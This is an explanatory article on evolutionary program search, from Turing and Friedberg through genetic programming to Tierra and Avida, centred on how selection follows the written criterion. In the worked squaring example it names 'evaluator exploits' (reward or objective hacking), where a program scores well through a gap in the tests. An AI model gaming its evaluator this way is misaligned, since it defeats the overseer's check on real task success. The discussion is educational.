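# Evolutionary search over programs and the problem of specifying success

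## How programs can be found by variation and selection

Program search means looking for a computer program with a desired behaviour by generating candidates, running them and keeping some of them. In evolutionary program search, *variation* makes new candidates from existing ones by changing an instruction at random, recombining pieces of two programs or, in systems of the 2020s, having a large language model edit the code. *Selection* is the choice of which programs to keep and vary further, and the *criterion* is the basis for that choice. The criterion may be a numerical score, survival in a computer's memory or victory over other programs.

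The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing in advance how the wanted program will work. It does require a criterion for success, and selection acts on that criterion as written, which may differ from what its author meant.

### Turing's two proposals

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1948) discussed how machines might come to show intelligent behaviour in *Intelligent machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory published only after his death. He thought that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He discussed intellectual search, cultural search and a "genetical or evolutionary search", which looks for a combination of genes, "the criterion being survival value". Nobody has to apply this criterion, because whatever fails to survive drops out.

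Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing proposed a version directed by a person. He wanted a program that could pass for a human in written conversation, and he estimated that about sixty people might write it by hand in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. To save time, he suggested writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and then teaching it. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter should see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. In Turing's analogy with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection.

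He hoped that this would go faster than natural evolution. Survival is a slow way of measuring advantages, and an intelligent experimenter ought to be able to speed it up. Nor does the experimenter have to wait for lucky accidents: on tracing the cause of some weakness, he can probably think of a mutation that would improve it. Turing still recommended a random element. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)", and he illustrated it with the hunt for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or draw numbers at random. Counting may have to cross a long stretch without solutions first; random drawing may try the same number twice, which matters little if there are several solutions. Turing thought that a machine could probably satisfy its teacher in very many ways, so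 he preferred the random method. (His own puzzle has a single solution, 81, so it explains the two methods better than it supports his preference.)

Turing also notes that if the teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He adds that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. A program search that returns one score per candidate conveys just as little information, and the person who reads the scores, much like Turing's teacher, sees only the programs' behaviour.

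### The loop

Most later systems run some version of the following cycle.

```
population = some starting programs, each with its score
repeat until time runs out or a score is high enough:
    parents = choose from population, favouring high scores
    child   = vary(parents)
    score   = evaluate(child)
    add child and its score to population
    if population is too large, discard some programs
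return the program with the best score
```

The *evaluator* is the code that runs a candidate program and returns its score. A *fitness function* is a criterion written as a formula or procedure that gives each program a number.

*Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2008), a tutorial, describes the classic method. It starts with programs assembled at random from the available instructions, runs each one to find its fitness, and picks one or two parents at a time with a probability that depends on fitness. Systems that use language models keep this cycle almost unchanged. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages that all existing systems of this kind share: storing a population, choosing parents, generating new programs and evaluating them. The language model performs the `vary` step, either by reading one parent and proposing an edit or by reading several and combining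 their ideas. Many of these systems also divide the population into "islands", which evolve separately and sometimes exchange programs, to help keep the programs diverse. The user still supplies the evaluation function.

Older methods changed programs blindly, whereas Liang and colleagues describe each edit by a language model as deliberate and semantically meaningful. Turing proposed something similar when he allowed the experimenter to think of a useful mutation, except that the language model now does this. A deliberate edit can still be a bad one, so the loop still has to run the program to score it.

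### Why programs are worth searching, and hard to search

A program can express any computation, so a search over programs is not confined to a fixed form, unlike a search that adjusts ten numbers in a formula. Stahl's *1960* (2013) makes this point about an experiment he ran as a graduate student at Wayne State University. He filled part of the memory of an IBM 650 computer with small programs that moved about, "ate" the non-zero numbers they met, and copied themselves with occasional random errors. Because these programs could use the machine's complete instruction set, they could in principle imitate a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any algorithm.

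Each creature occupied 32 words of memory, and each word held ten decimal digits, so there were 10<sup>320</sup> possible creatures of that size, far too many to try them all. Stahl made a single production run, in February 1960, and found the results disappointing.

With *k* instructions to choose from, there are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> programs of *n* lines. Three instructions give 9 programs of two lines, 59,049 of ten lines and about 3.5 billion of twenty. There are too many programs of any useful length to try them all, so a search has to start from one that partly works and make small changes to it. But small changes to a program can have large effects. Deleting one line may stop the program from working altogether, whereas slightly changing a number in a smooth formula usually changes the output only a little.

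In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) measured how often programs still pass their tests after random changes. They took 22 existing programs, with over 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests between them, and randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code. On average, programs still passed their tests after 36.8% of the changes, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%. The tests therefore detected a failure after nearly two changes in three, which is a high rate but lower than software's reputation for brittleness would suggest. One reason is that the same job can be coded in many different ways. For example, a common sorting method splits a list in two and sorts each part, and the output is the same whichever part it sorts first.

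These figures could make the search look easier than it is. A change that leaves the test results the same is harmless, but it isn't an improvement. The study also started with working programs that people had written, and the mutations only rearranged their code. Turing's remark seems more accurate for programs in general. He said that most of what one could put into a machine would make it do something that nobody can make sense of.

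### A worked example

Suppose a machine has a single memory cell, the accumulator, which starts at 0, and three instructions. ADD x adds the input x to the accumulator, MUL x multiplies the accumulator by x, and ADD 1 adds one. The designer's *intended aim* is a program that leaves x² in the accumulator for every whole number x from 0 upwards. No evaluator can try every x, so the designer writes one that tries x = 0 and x = 1 and counts the right answers. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended aim. It is also the criterion, because programs are selected by their count.

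| Program | Result | Right answers at x = 0 and x = 1 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD x | x | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| MUL x | 0 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| ADD 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| ADD x, MUL x | x² | 2 of 2 | 4 |
| ADD x, MUL x, MUL x | x³ | 2 of 2 | 8 |

The one-line program ADD x gets a perfect score, but at x = 2 it returns 2 where the designer wanted 4. Here x = 2 is a *held-out test*, one that plays no part in selection and that the designer uses to check the result.

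It would be odd to blame the search for this, because ADD x scores as well as any program can on everything the evaluator measures. Searching longer need not help either. A correct program, such as ADD x followed by MUL x, only ties with ADD x, and a rule that breaks ties in favour of the shorter program would choose ADD x. Of the 39 programs of one, two or three lines, nine pass both tests, and only three of those compute x².

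The designer can fix the evaluator by adding x = 2 to it, and will then need another input as a held-out test. This fix is complete in this tiny language because the three instructions can build only polynomials with non-negative whole-number coefficients. An output of 0 at x = 0 means that there is no constant term, an output of 1 at x = 1 then means that the polynomial is a single power of x, and an output of 4 at x = 2 means that this power is the square. Richer languages offer no such guarantee, because a program that can choose its output according to its input can store the answer to every test on a finite list and return nonsense for everything else. A program that scores well through a gap in the evaluator, without meeting the intended aim, is an *evaluator exploit*; researchers also call this reward hacking or objective hacking. ADD x is a small example. There are formal results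 on when a proxy must diverge from an aim, but this example needs only arithmetic.

With real software, nobody can count the cases like this. Schulte and colleagues drew the programs that meet the specification and the programs that pass the tests as two overlapping regions, and noted that the relative sizes of the regions and their overlap are unknown. They judged the tests to be an acceptable proxy in their own programs. They also found that the gap between the tests and the specification can help the designer. They planted bugs in 11 programs, generated 5,000 variants that still passed the available tests, and then ran the variants on withheld tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant passed the withheld test that exposed the bug, even though the variants had not been selected for fixing it.

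### Kinds of criterion

The squaring example uses a *fixed answer*: the designer knows the right output for each input and checks for it. Friedberg's 1958 learning machine was judged in the same way. Researchers in automatic software repair use *tests*, often ones that programmers had written for other purposes. Where nobody knows the best answer, as in many mathematical problems, the user can supply a *written evaluator* that scores any valid attempt. For code that works but runs too slowly, the criterion can be *speed*, combined with a check that the faster program still gives the right output. When the evolving program is itself a tool for writing programs, researchers have scored it on a *benchmark*, a standard collection of tasks. *Novelty* differs from the other criteria that a designer computes because it favours programs that behave differently from earlier ones, regardless of how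 well they do.

The last kind, *survival or victory*, is the oldest in practice. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first evolution experiments on a computer at Princeton in 1953. His world was a strip of squares, each empty or holding a small whole number. The numbers copied themselves into other squares according to fixed rules. In his earliest trials, done by hand on graph paper, mutation had produced only more numbers. He then required each number to have a "helper" nearby before it could copy itself, and groups of cooperating numbers emerged. When he set successful groups from different stages against each other, he concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive. In 1959 and 1960 he used a board game called Tac Tix to decide which of two groups would occupy a contested square. Skill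 at the game rose in several runs but not all, and in at least one run a parasite evolved that stopped its host from improving further.

Survival is a proxy only when the experimenter hopes for something else from the programs that survive. Barricelli wanted complexity comparable to that of living organisms. His host at Princeton, John von Neumann, had by 1948 proposed a design for machines that would copy themselves, with inheritable mutations, and he hoped that their descendants would grow complex enough to solve hard scientific problems. According to Stahl, evolution in Barricelli's world always stalled at a modest level of complexity.

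### Open-endedness

The hope for a process that doesn't stall now goes by the name of open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave it a precise definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be programs, game strategies or anything else. An observer watches, and tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the artifact of time T after seeing everything up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable:

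- *Novel*: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- *Learnable*: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random noise is not novel for long, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and only chance remains. If someone keeps switching the set to new, unrelated kinds of noise, the output stays novel but is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Novelty and learnability also depend on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be novel and learnable for an engineering student, but not learnable for a mouse and not novel for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace.

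Searching for x², by contrast, is closed-ended. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes closed-ended work as work in which the task, the vocabulary, the objective and the verifier are all fixed in advance. Once the search finds the correct program, there is nothing more to find. A fixed criterion does not always close a process, however. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players of Go, as open-ended for human observers, although the rule for winning never changed. It played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, and new strategies kept appearing. In their account, such systems often stall because their supply of problems is limited. AdA, an agent that trained on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated world, began to run out of novelty after about a month, partly because its neural network was too small. POET,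 which evolves terrains together with the agents that cross them, will level off when its agents can cross every terrain the system can represent.

Definitions of open-endedness differ. Some require growing diversity and complexity, while another treats it as exploration without an explicit goal. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) lists these but adopts the definition based on novelty and learnability, which it notes is subjective because it depends on an observer.

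Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make the more serious objection that a system could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They ask how much information about its environment a learner must have to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if some learner can make that quantity grow in proportion to time. A choice among a finite set of actions can never qualify, because identifying one of them takes only a limited amount of information. For the 39 short programs above, it takes at most about 5.3 bits.

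This criticism seems right, because a system can be surprising in a learnable way without being capable, and someone who hopes for von Neumann's problem-solving machines wants capability. But the alternative needs a reward that somebody has to write down, which brings back the difficulty with x². The definition by novelty and learnability requires only an observer, though Hughes and colleagues add that the observer must decide how to measure prediction error before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could throw away the system's artifacts, make up more interesting ones, and declare the system open-ended because of those.

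## Friedberg's learning machine and the genetic programming that followed

Richard Friedberg, then a student at Harvard Medical School, ran the first full experiment in selecting a program's instructions by their success. He spent part of the summer of 1957 at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, where he used an IBM 704 computer to simulate a much simpler machine that he called Herman. Herman was an attempt to build a machine that could do things without precise instructions. Friedberg explained his motive in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, in *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (January 1958). He thought that if machines were ever to translate languages or practise a profession, people must either build machines of this kind or reduce these activities to an exact science.

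### Herman, the Teacher and the Learner

Herman ran programs of 64 instructions, each in a numbered location, on 64 single bits of data. Each instruction was a 14-bit number, in which two bits specified one of four operations and the other twelve specified the two locations it used. Every 14-bit number was a valid instruction, so a random change could make a program useless but never illegal. With 16,384 possible instructions for each location, there were about 10<sup>270</sup> possible programs.

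A second part of the simulation, the Teacher, put input bits into Herman's data, let the program run and checked one assigned output bit. One task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The Teacher needed only the right answer for each input, and it reported only success or failure.

The third part, the Learner, chose the instructions. It kept two rival instructions for each location, one of them in use, and a "success number" for each instruction. When a run succeeded, all the instructions in use received credit. The Learner tended to use the rival with the better record, and it occasionally replaced an instruction with a random new one. In the first part of *A Learning Machine* (1958), Friedberg described the principle as trying many programs and choosing, for each location, the instruction most often associated with a successful result.

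The method assumes that an instruction that helps at all will, on average, accumulate successes somewhat faster than its rival, even if it appears in many bad programs. AND poses a predictable difficulty. The right answer is 0 for three of the four possible inputs, so if the inputs come up equally often, an instruction that ignores them and writes 0 into the output bit will earn credit three times out of four.

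### Slower than chance

Friedberg reported "limited success". The machine did solve some very simple problems, but at a high price. According to *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), a conference paper on ways to shorten the process, Herman made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial, on one of the simplest tasks that Friedberg could imagine. (A single run with a one-bit answer often comes out right by luck, so "successful trial" presumably means a program that did the task reliably.)

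To judge whether that is a lot, we can compare it with a random search, which draws all 64 instructions afresh for every attempt without using the results of earlier ones. Marvin Minsky, a mathematician at MIT and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made this comparison in his 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that Friedberg's machine took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance.

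His figure is consistent with the number of errors, though it sounds implausible. If one particular instruction is enough for the task, each of the 64 locations in a random program has a 1 in 16,384 chance of holding it, so about one random program in 256 contains it. Some of those programs will still fail, because Herman never reaches the instruction or later overwrites its result. A random search should therefore need some hundreds of attempts, and a thousand times that is several hundred thousand.

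The Learner did worse than random search partly because it changed its program one instruction at a time, so each program was nearly a copy of the last. If, for illustration, the jumps in a program take Herman through only 8 of its 64 instructions, then seven out of eight single changes have no effect on what the program does, and the Teacher spends the next run judging behaviour it has already judged. Random search doesn't waste attempts this way. This waste would account for only a factor of eight in a thousandfold difference. The rest presumably came from instructions that stayed in use because they had picked up good records they didn't deserve.

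In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine by changing how it generated programs and rewarded instructions. In some runs they also gave it a few useful instructions to start with. The machine then did only a little worse than chance. They also found that machines without the scoring mechanism generally did worse than machines with it, and concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn.

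Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement only made the search more random, by making it take larger steps, so its performance moved closer to that of chance. He wanted to see some results better than chance before anyone claimed that the learning mechanism worked.

The two sides were making different comparisons, and both may have been right. Among machines that search the space of programs in small steps, those that keep scores may well do better than those that don't. But a machine that takes small steps and keeps scores could still do worse than one that picks programs at random. Minsky's comparison was with random search, which is the one that matters to anyone who wants to end up with a program, and by that comparison the success numbers had not proved useful.

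Friedberg had never claimed much for the machine. It had succeeded on its problems, he told The Harvard Crimson, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about". He said he was as close to his ultimate goals as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

### Flat ground and shared credit

Minsky's survey also gives a general account of why the machine failed. He points out that being able to tell which of two attempts is better gives no advantage by itself over trying everything. We also need some reason to expect that attempts resembling a good one will themselves be good, which requires a structure that ties related attempts together. He calls such a structure a "heuristic connection". A smooth formula has one, so we can improve its settings in small steps, a method known as hill-climbing. Hill-climbing is very attractive because the work of finding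 the uphill direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings.

Herman's neighbouring programs were those that differed in one instruction, and they did not form a hill. Minsky describes a "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest: a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. On flat ground a search that takes small steps wanders without learning anything. People often suppose that the main danger in hill-climbing is getting stuck on a minor peak. Minsky thought that for really difficult problems the trouble is usually to find any significant peak at all. (Friedberg's group had itself blamed part of the failure on small steps.)

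His other explanation concerns what is now called the *credit-assignment problem*. Each run of Herman produced a single result for the joint effect of many instructions, and the Learner had to divide the credit among them. Giving each instruction an equal share works if they contribute independently, but they seldom do. Suppose one location has to store an intermediate result and a later location has to read it. The Learner has two candidate instructions for each location, which differ only in whether they use cell 5 or cell 6.

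| First location | Second location | Result |
|---|---|---|
| store in cell 5 | read cell 5 | success |
| store in cell 5 | read cell 6 | failure |
| store in cell 6 | read cell 5 | failure |
| store in cell 6 | read cell 6 | success |

If the Learner tries all four combinations equally often, each instruction succeeds exactly half the time. The success numbers therefore stay equal however long the machine runs, even though two of the four programs are perfect. Identifying those two would require records of how pairs of instructions performed, which the Learner did not keep. As Minsky put it, the credit for a working program belongs to "functional groups of instructions", such as subroutines.

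He also agreed with Allen Newell that a result of win, lose or draw probably contains too little information for a machine to learn a complex game in any reasonable time. Turing had made much the same point about rewards and punishments. Newell proposed breaking the problem into subgoals and reinforcing whatever achieves each of them, so that a single game gives the machine many results to learn from.

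### What a second part costs

*Some experiments in machine learning* extends the calculation to a task made up of two tasks as simple as the first, and finds that it would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing. To see why, let N be the number of attempts needed for one part, and take N to be 300,000. The chance that an attempt gets this part right is then about 1 in N. If the Teacher rewards only the complete result, both parts have to come right in the same attempt, and if they are independent, the chance of this is

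1/N × 1/N = 1/N<sup>2</sup>

which means about 90 billion attempts. Now suppose that the Teacher can judge the parts separately, and that the machine keeps the first while it looks for the second. The costs then add, and 2N = 600,000 attempts are enough, fewer by a factor of 150,000. With k parts the comparison is between N<sup>k</sup> and kN. Minsky has this kind of saving in mind when he says that a successful division reduces the search time "not by a mere fraction, but by a fractional exponent".

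Friedberg and colleagues found the same thing in practice. In their second paper, which also treats the automatic debugging of programs as a kind of search, they did better when they divided a problem into parts and took them in order of difficulty. Minsky regarded this as a real success, but the improvement came from dividing the problem, since, as he noted, the demonstration used no reinforcement.

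But the saving in the calculation above depends on a Teacher that can recognise a correct first part when the second is still missing, so somebody has to know what the parts are and write a criterion for each. Minsky accepted this, and did not expect a learning system to handle very hard problems without a graded sequence of easier ones, each solvable with what the machine had learnt from those before it. The only alternatives he saw were to give the machine advanced resources at the start, or to allow it the "fantastic exploratory processes" found perhaps only in the history of life. He added that even life must have developed special mechanisms early on, such as the crossing-over of chromosomes, that keep together groups of genes that solve part of a problem.

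### Programs as trees

Genetic programming used something like that last suggestion. Nichael Cramer described an early form in 1985, when he evolved short programs to multiply two numbers, and John Koza developed the method on a large scale in his book *Genetic Programming* (1992). Their programs were trees rather than lists of instructions in fixed locations. The tree for the formula x·x + 1, for example, has an addition at the top with two branches below it. One branch leads to a multiplication with two x's under it, and the other leads to the number 1. Each point in the tree, together with everything below it, is a subtree that computes its own value.

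The change affects all three of the weaknesses that Minsky had found. The main source of variation is *crossover*, in which two parents swap subtrees, so neighbouring programs are no longer those that differ in a single instruction. A subtree is also a functional group in Minsky's sense, because it contains everything needed to compute its value (though not the surrounding code that made the value useful). Genetic programming scores whole programs instead of dividing credit among their parts, and a subtree spreads if the programs that contain it do well. Users also usually replaced the Teacher's pass-or-fail verdict with a graded score, so that a nearly correct program beats a badly wrong one.

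Koza often illustrated the method with *symbolic regression*, the search for a formula that fits given data. Ordinary curve-fitting assumes a form, such as a straight line, and adjusts its numbers, whereas symbolic regression has to find the form as well. Suppose that the data come from x² + x + 1 at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the right outputs are 1, 1, 3 and 7. A program's score is its total error, the sum of the distances between its outputs and the right ones, and lower is better. Two programs in the population are x·x + 1 and 2·(x + 1):

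```
  Parent A              Parent B

      +                     *
     / \                   / \
    *  [1]                2  [+]
   / \                       / \
  x   x                     x   1
```

The brackets mark the crossover points. Crossover swaps the 1 in parent A with the subtree x + 1 in parent B.

| Program | Outputs at x = −1, 0, 1, 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A: x·x + 1 | 2, 1, 2, 5 | 4 |
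| Parent B: 2·(x + 1) | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| First child: x·x + (x + 1) | 1, 1, 3, 7 | 0 |
| Second child: 2·1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |

The first child is the formula we wanted, while the second is worse than either parent. A Teacher that accepted only perfect programs would have failed both parents, so selection would not have favored them. With graded errors, they can outlast a program like 2·1 and breed.

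The crossover points in this example were chosen to make it work. Each parent has five points, which makes 25 possible exchanges. If we look only at the child that keeps parent A's trunk, three exchanges produce the right formula, all by bringing in x + 1. Ten produce a child with the same error as the parents, and twelve produce a worse one. No exchange reduces the error without eliminating it, so even with a graded score and subtrees to exchange, the only improvement here is a jump straight to the answer. Three chances in 25 is still an excellent rate for a search over programs, and it is that high because parent B already contained the piece that parent A lacked.

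As with the squaring programs, a wrong formula can get a perfect score. Adding (x + 1)·x·(x − 1)·(x − 2) to the correct formula changes none of the four tested outputs, but gives 37 instead of 13 at x = 3.

### What trees and graded scores leave unsolved

A graded score helps only if programs that are closer to working score better, and for some problems they don't. Suppose the task is to say whether an odd number of ten input bits are 1. Any program that ignores at least one bit gets exactly 512 of the 1,024 possible cases right, because flipping that bit changes the correct answer but not the program's output. A program that correctly combines nine of the bits therefore scores no better than one that always answers 0, so counting right answers doesn't remove Minsky's mesa.

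The user of genetic programming also supplies much more than a criterion. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists five preparatory steps: the user specifies the terminals (inputs and constants that can stand at the ends of branches), the basic functions, the fitness measure, the parameters of the run, and the rule for stopping and naming a result. The terminals and functions determine which programs the search can reach. If our example had allowed only addition, no run, however long, would have found x² + x + 1, because adding x's and constants gives only straight lines. A well-chosen set of functions may contain much of the solution. Such a set is one of Minsky's alternatives, advanced resources given at the start, and some of the credit for an evolved program should go to whoever chose it.

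Minsky had also wanted machines to reuse earlier results in a hierarchy. Crossover can copy a useful subtree, but the copies change separately, and a program that needs the same calculation in five places has to acquire it five times. Koza later addressed this by evolving programs with several branches, some of which serve as subroutines that the main branch can call. This is why the tutorial has users specify terminals and functions "for each branch" of the program. The search must also find subroutines and calls that work together.

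Evolved trees also tend to grow during a run, often without any matching improvement in score. This growth of useless code is called *bloat*. One explanation is that useless code protects useful code from crossover. The correct formula x·x + (x + 1) has seven points, and an exchange at any of them is likely to spoil it. Adding 0·T, where T is a meaningless subtree of 13 points, leaves the outputs unchanged but enlarges the tree to 23 points. If crossover picks among these evenly, it will pick a point inside T, where it can do no harm, 13 times out of 23. The padded program scores no better than the short one, but its children are more likely to inherit its score. Another explanation is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that does not select for length will drift towards long programs.

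On either account, the growth results from selection acting on the criterion as written. The designer would have liked a short, readable program that runs quickly, but the total error doesn't measure length. The obvious remedy is to add a penalty for size, but the penalty has to be chosen carefully. Suppose each point in a tree adds a penalty of 1 to the score. The correct formula has no error and seven points, so it scores 7. The wrong formula x + 2 has an error of 4 and three points, so it also scores 7. With any higher penalty per point, the wrong formula wins. Many systems set a fixed limit on size instead, which avoids this trade-off but requires a guess about how large the answer is.

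Limited computing power was a further obstacle, though it has eased a great deal since 1958. *AI Programmer* (2017), which describes a system for generating programs with a genetic algorithm, attributes part of the slow progress of automatic programming to a lack of computing power. It also cites earlier work on why genetic programming had grown slowly despite successes in several practical fields. Its developers believed theirs was the first complete system of the kind to make rapid progress on non-trivial programs using ordinary commercial hardware, although one of the tasks involved only Fibonacci numbers up to 233, the largest that fits in a single byte. Faster machines let a search try more programs, but where adding a second part raises the number of programs to try from N to N<sup>2</sup>, a computer 1,000 times faster still covers little of the search.

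## Tierra, Avida and Core War: programs that survive by copying or fighting

Barricelli's numbers didn't need the written fitness function that genetic programming requires, because they only had to keep copying themselves. The biologist Thomas Ray later applied the same idea to complete programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for processor time and memory. Ray made the programs copy themselves because he argued that a simulator that copies programs must also decide which ones to copy, and he thought such artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection.

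### Ray's machine and its ancestor

Ray modeled Tierra on the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared in a short time, rather than on the origin of life. So he wrote the first creature by hand and hoped that diversity would follow.

The creatures live in a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which held 60,000 instructions in most of his runs. Each creature has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns executing a short slice of instructions. A creature can write only to its own memory and to one block it has requested for an offspring, but it can read and run code anywhere in the soup.

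Ray designed Tierra's instruction set to tolerate mutation better than ordinary machine code does. Ordinary instructions contain numbers, such as the exact address to jump to, which makes the number of possible instructions enormous. Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, has only ten basic operations in some versions, but Ray estimated that it has about 10<sup>11</sup> distinct instructions once the numbers are included. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. A jump is instead followed by a pattern of two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. If the pattern is 0001, the machine searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there. Ray took this method, called *address by template*, from biology, where molecules interact when their shapes match.

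The ancestor is 80 instructions long, and 48 of these are do-nothing instructions that form templates. It works as follows:

1. It finds the pattern at its own beginning and the pattern at its end, and subtracts the two addresses to get its size.
2. It requests a free block of that size.
3. It calls its copy procedure, which copies its instructions into the new block one at a time.
4. It divides, which gives the offspring a processor of its own, and goes back to step 2.

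The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 instructions, around 375 descendants of a single ancestor fill the soup, along with their unfinished offspring.

Ray made the copying imperfect. The system flips one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. It also flips bits anywhere in the soup at a lower rate, and most instructions occasionally give a result that is off by one. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing creatures from the top of a queue. New creatures join at the bottom, and a creature can move up a place whenever it executes an instruction that causes an error, so the reaper tends to remove old and faulty creatures.

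### Parasites and their hosts

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. A single flipped bit can produce one. The ancestor marks the start of its copy procedure with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. If a mutation changes the third digit of the copy marker to 1, the two patterns become identical. The mutant then treats the copy marker as its end, calculates its size as 45, and copies only its first 45 instructions, which don't include the copy procedure.

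That offspring cannot reproduce alone. But its call for a copy procedure searches the surrounding memory, generally within 200 to 400 instructions, and creatures are allowed to run one another's code. If a complete creature is within range, the short one uses that host's copy procedure and reproduces faster than the host because it has less to copy. The parasite does not harm the host directly, but it competes with it for space. When hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copy procedure and generate errors, so the reaper removes them and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

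Ray found a series of further forms, each of which depended on the creatures around it.

| Length | How the creature lives |
|---|---|
| 45 | Parasite that runs the copy procedure of a host |
| 79 | Host that resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Parasite that can persist alongside the resistant host |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite that takes over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Social creature that can copy itself only next to others like it |
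| 27 | Cheater that intercepts control as it passes between social creatures |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite calls the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, control passes to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite. The loop loads the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's location and size, so from then on the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left communities of close relatives, in which the social creatures then evolved.

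Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray put hosts of 20 sizes together without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same community, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million instructions.

### Who chose the criterion?

Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had predefined nothing except "the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in", meaning the architecture of the computer. In his paper he wrote that the creatures invent their own fitness functions. Both remarks fairly describe the parasites. Ray never specified that using a neighbour's code should be an advantage, and how much it helps depends on how many neighbours have code worth using.

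The physics, however, does a great deal of selecting. Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, derived the fitness of a creature in Tierra from the rules of the machine. Let a be the number of instructions that a creature may execute per turn, and g the number it needs to make one offspring. It then produces α = a/g offspring per turn. In a full soup of n creatures, where ⟨α⟩ is the average of α, there are n⟨α⟩ births per turn. A creature reaches the top of the reaper's queue after about n births, so it lives for 1/⟨α⟩ turns. Its number of offspring per lifetime is therefore

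d = α/⟨α⟩

if we ignore the places that creatures gain or lose in the queue by making errors. Suppose the whole population needs 813 instructions per copy, and a mutation produces a creature that needs only 600. With equal turns, the mutant leaves 813/600, or about 1.36, offspring where the others leave one. Nobody wrote this score into Tierra, but anyone who knows the rules can calculate it. A parasite's g has no fixed value, since it depends on whether a host is nearby, and that is the part that the creatures supply themselves.

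Adami concedes in a footnote that selection in Tierra is "necessarily dictated by the user-specified environment", and suggests that "internal" selection would be more accurate than "natural". Survival was always the criterion, but Ray could influence which lengths survived by making each creature's turn constant or tying it to the creature's size. Constant turns favour short creatures, which have less to copy, and they produced small parasites and their ecology. When Ray gave larger creatures more than their share of time, sizes usually rose to a plateau in the upper hundreds of instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000.

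Survival in such a world also may not produce anything a person wants. Ray quotes Peter Cariani, who studied emergence in robots, warning that devices which evolve their own criteria would not be useful to us, because those criteria might diverge from ours. To get particular abilities from self-copying programs, an experimenter has to make those abilities help the programs copy themselves.

### Avida: rewards for logic

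Avida, a later platform in the same tradition, gives extra processor time to programs that carry out chosen tasks. It also places the programs on a grid and gives each private memory. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability can evolve by small steps.

Each population started with 3,600 identical organisms, each a loop of 50 instructions. Only 15 were needed for efficient copying, and the other 35 did nothing. An organism could gain extra processing time by reading 32-bit strings and writing out the correct result of a logical operation on them. A single wrong bit forfeited the reward, and each operation was rewarded only once in a lifetime. The language had one logical instruction, nand, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Organisms had to build all other logical functions from nand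 steps, and the reward doubled with each additional step a function required.

| Fewest nand steps | Functions | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, "A or not B" | 4 |
| 3 | OR, "A and not B" | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

EQU, the hardest function, returns 1 wherever the two inputs are equal. The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets 2<sup>25</sup> (about 33 million) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none.

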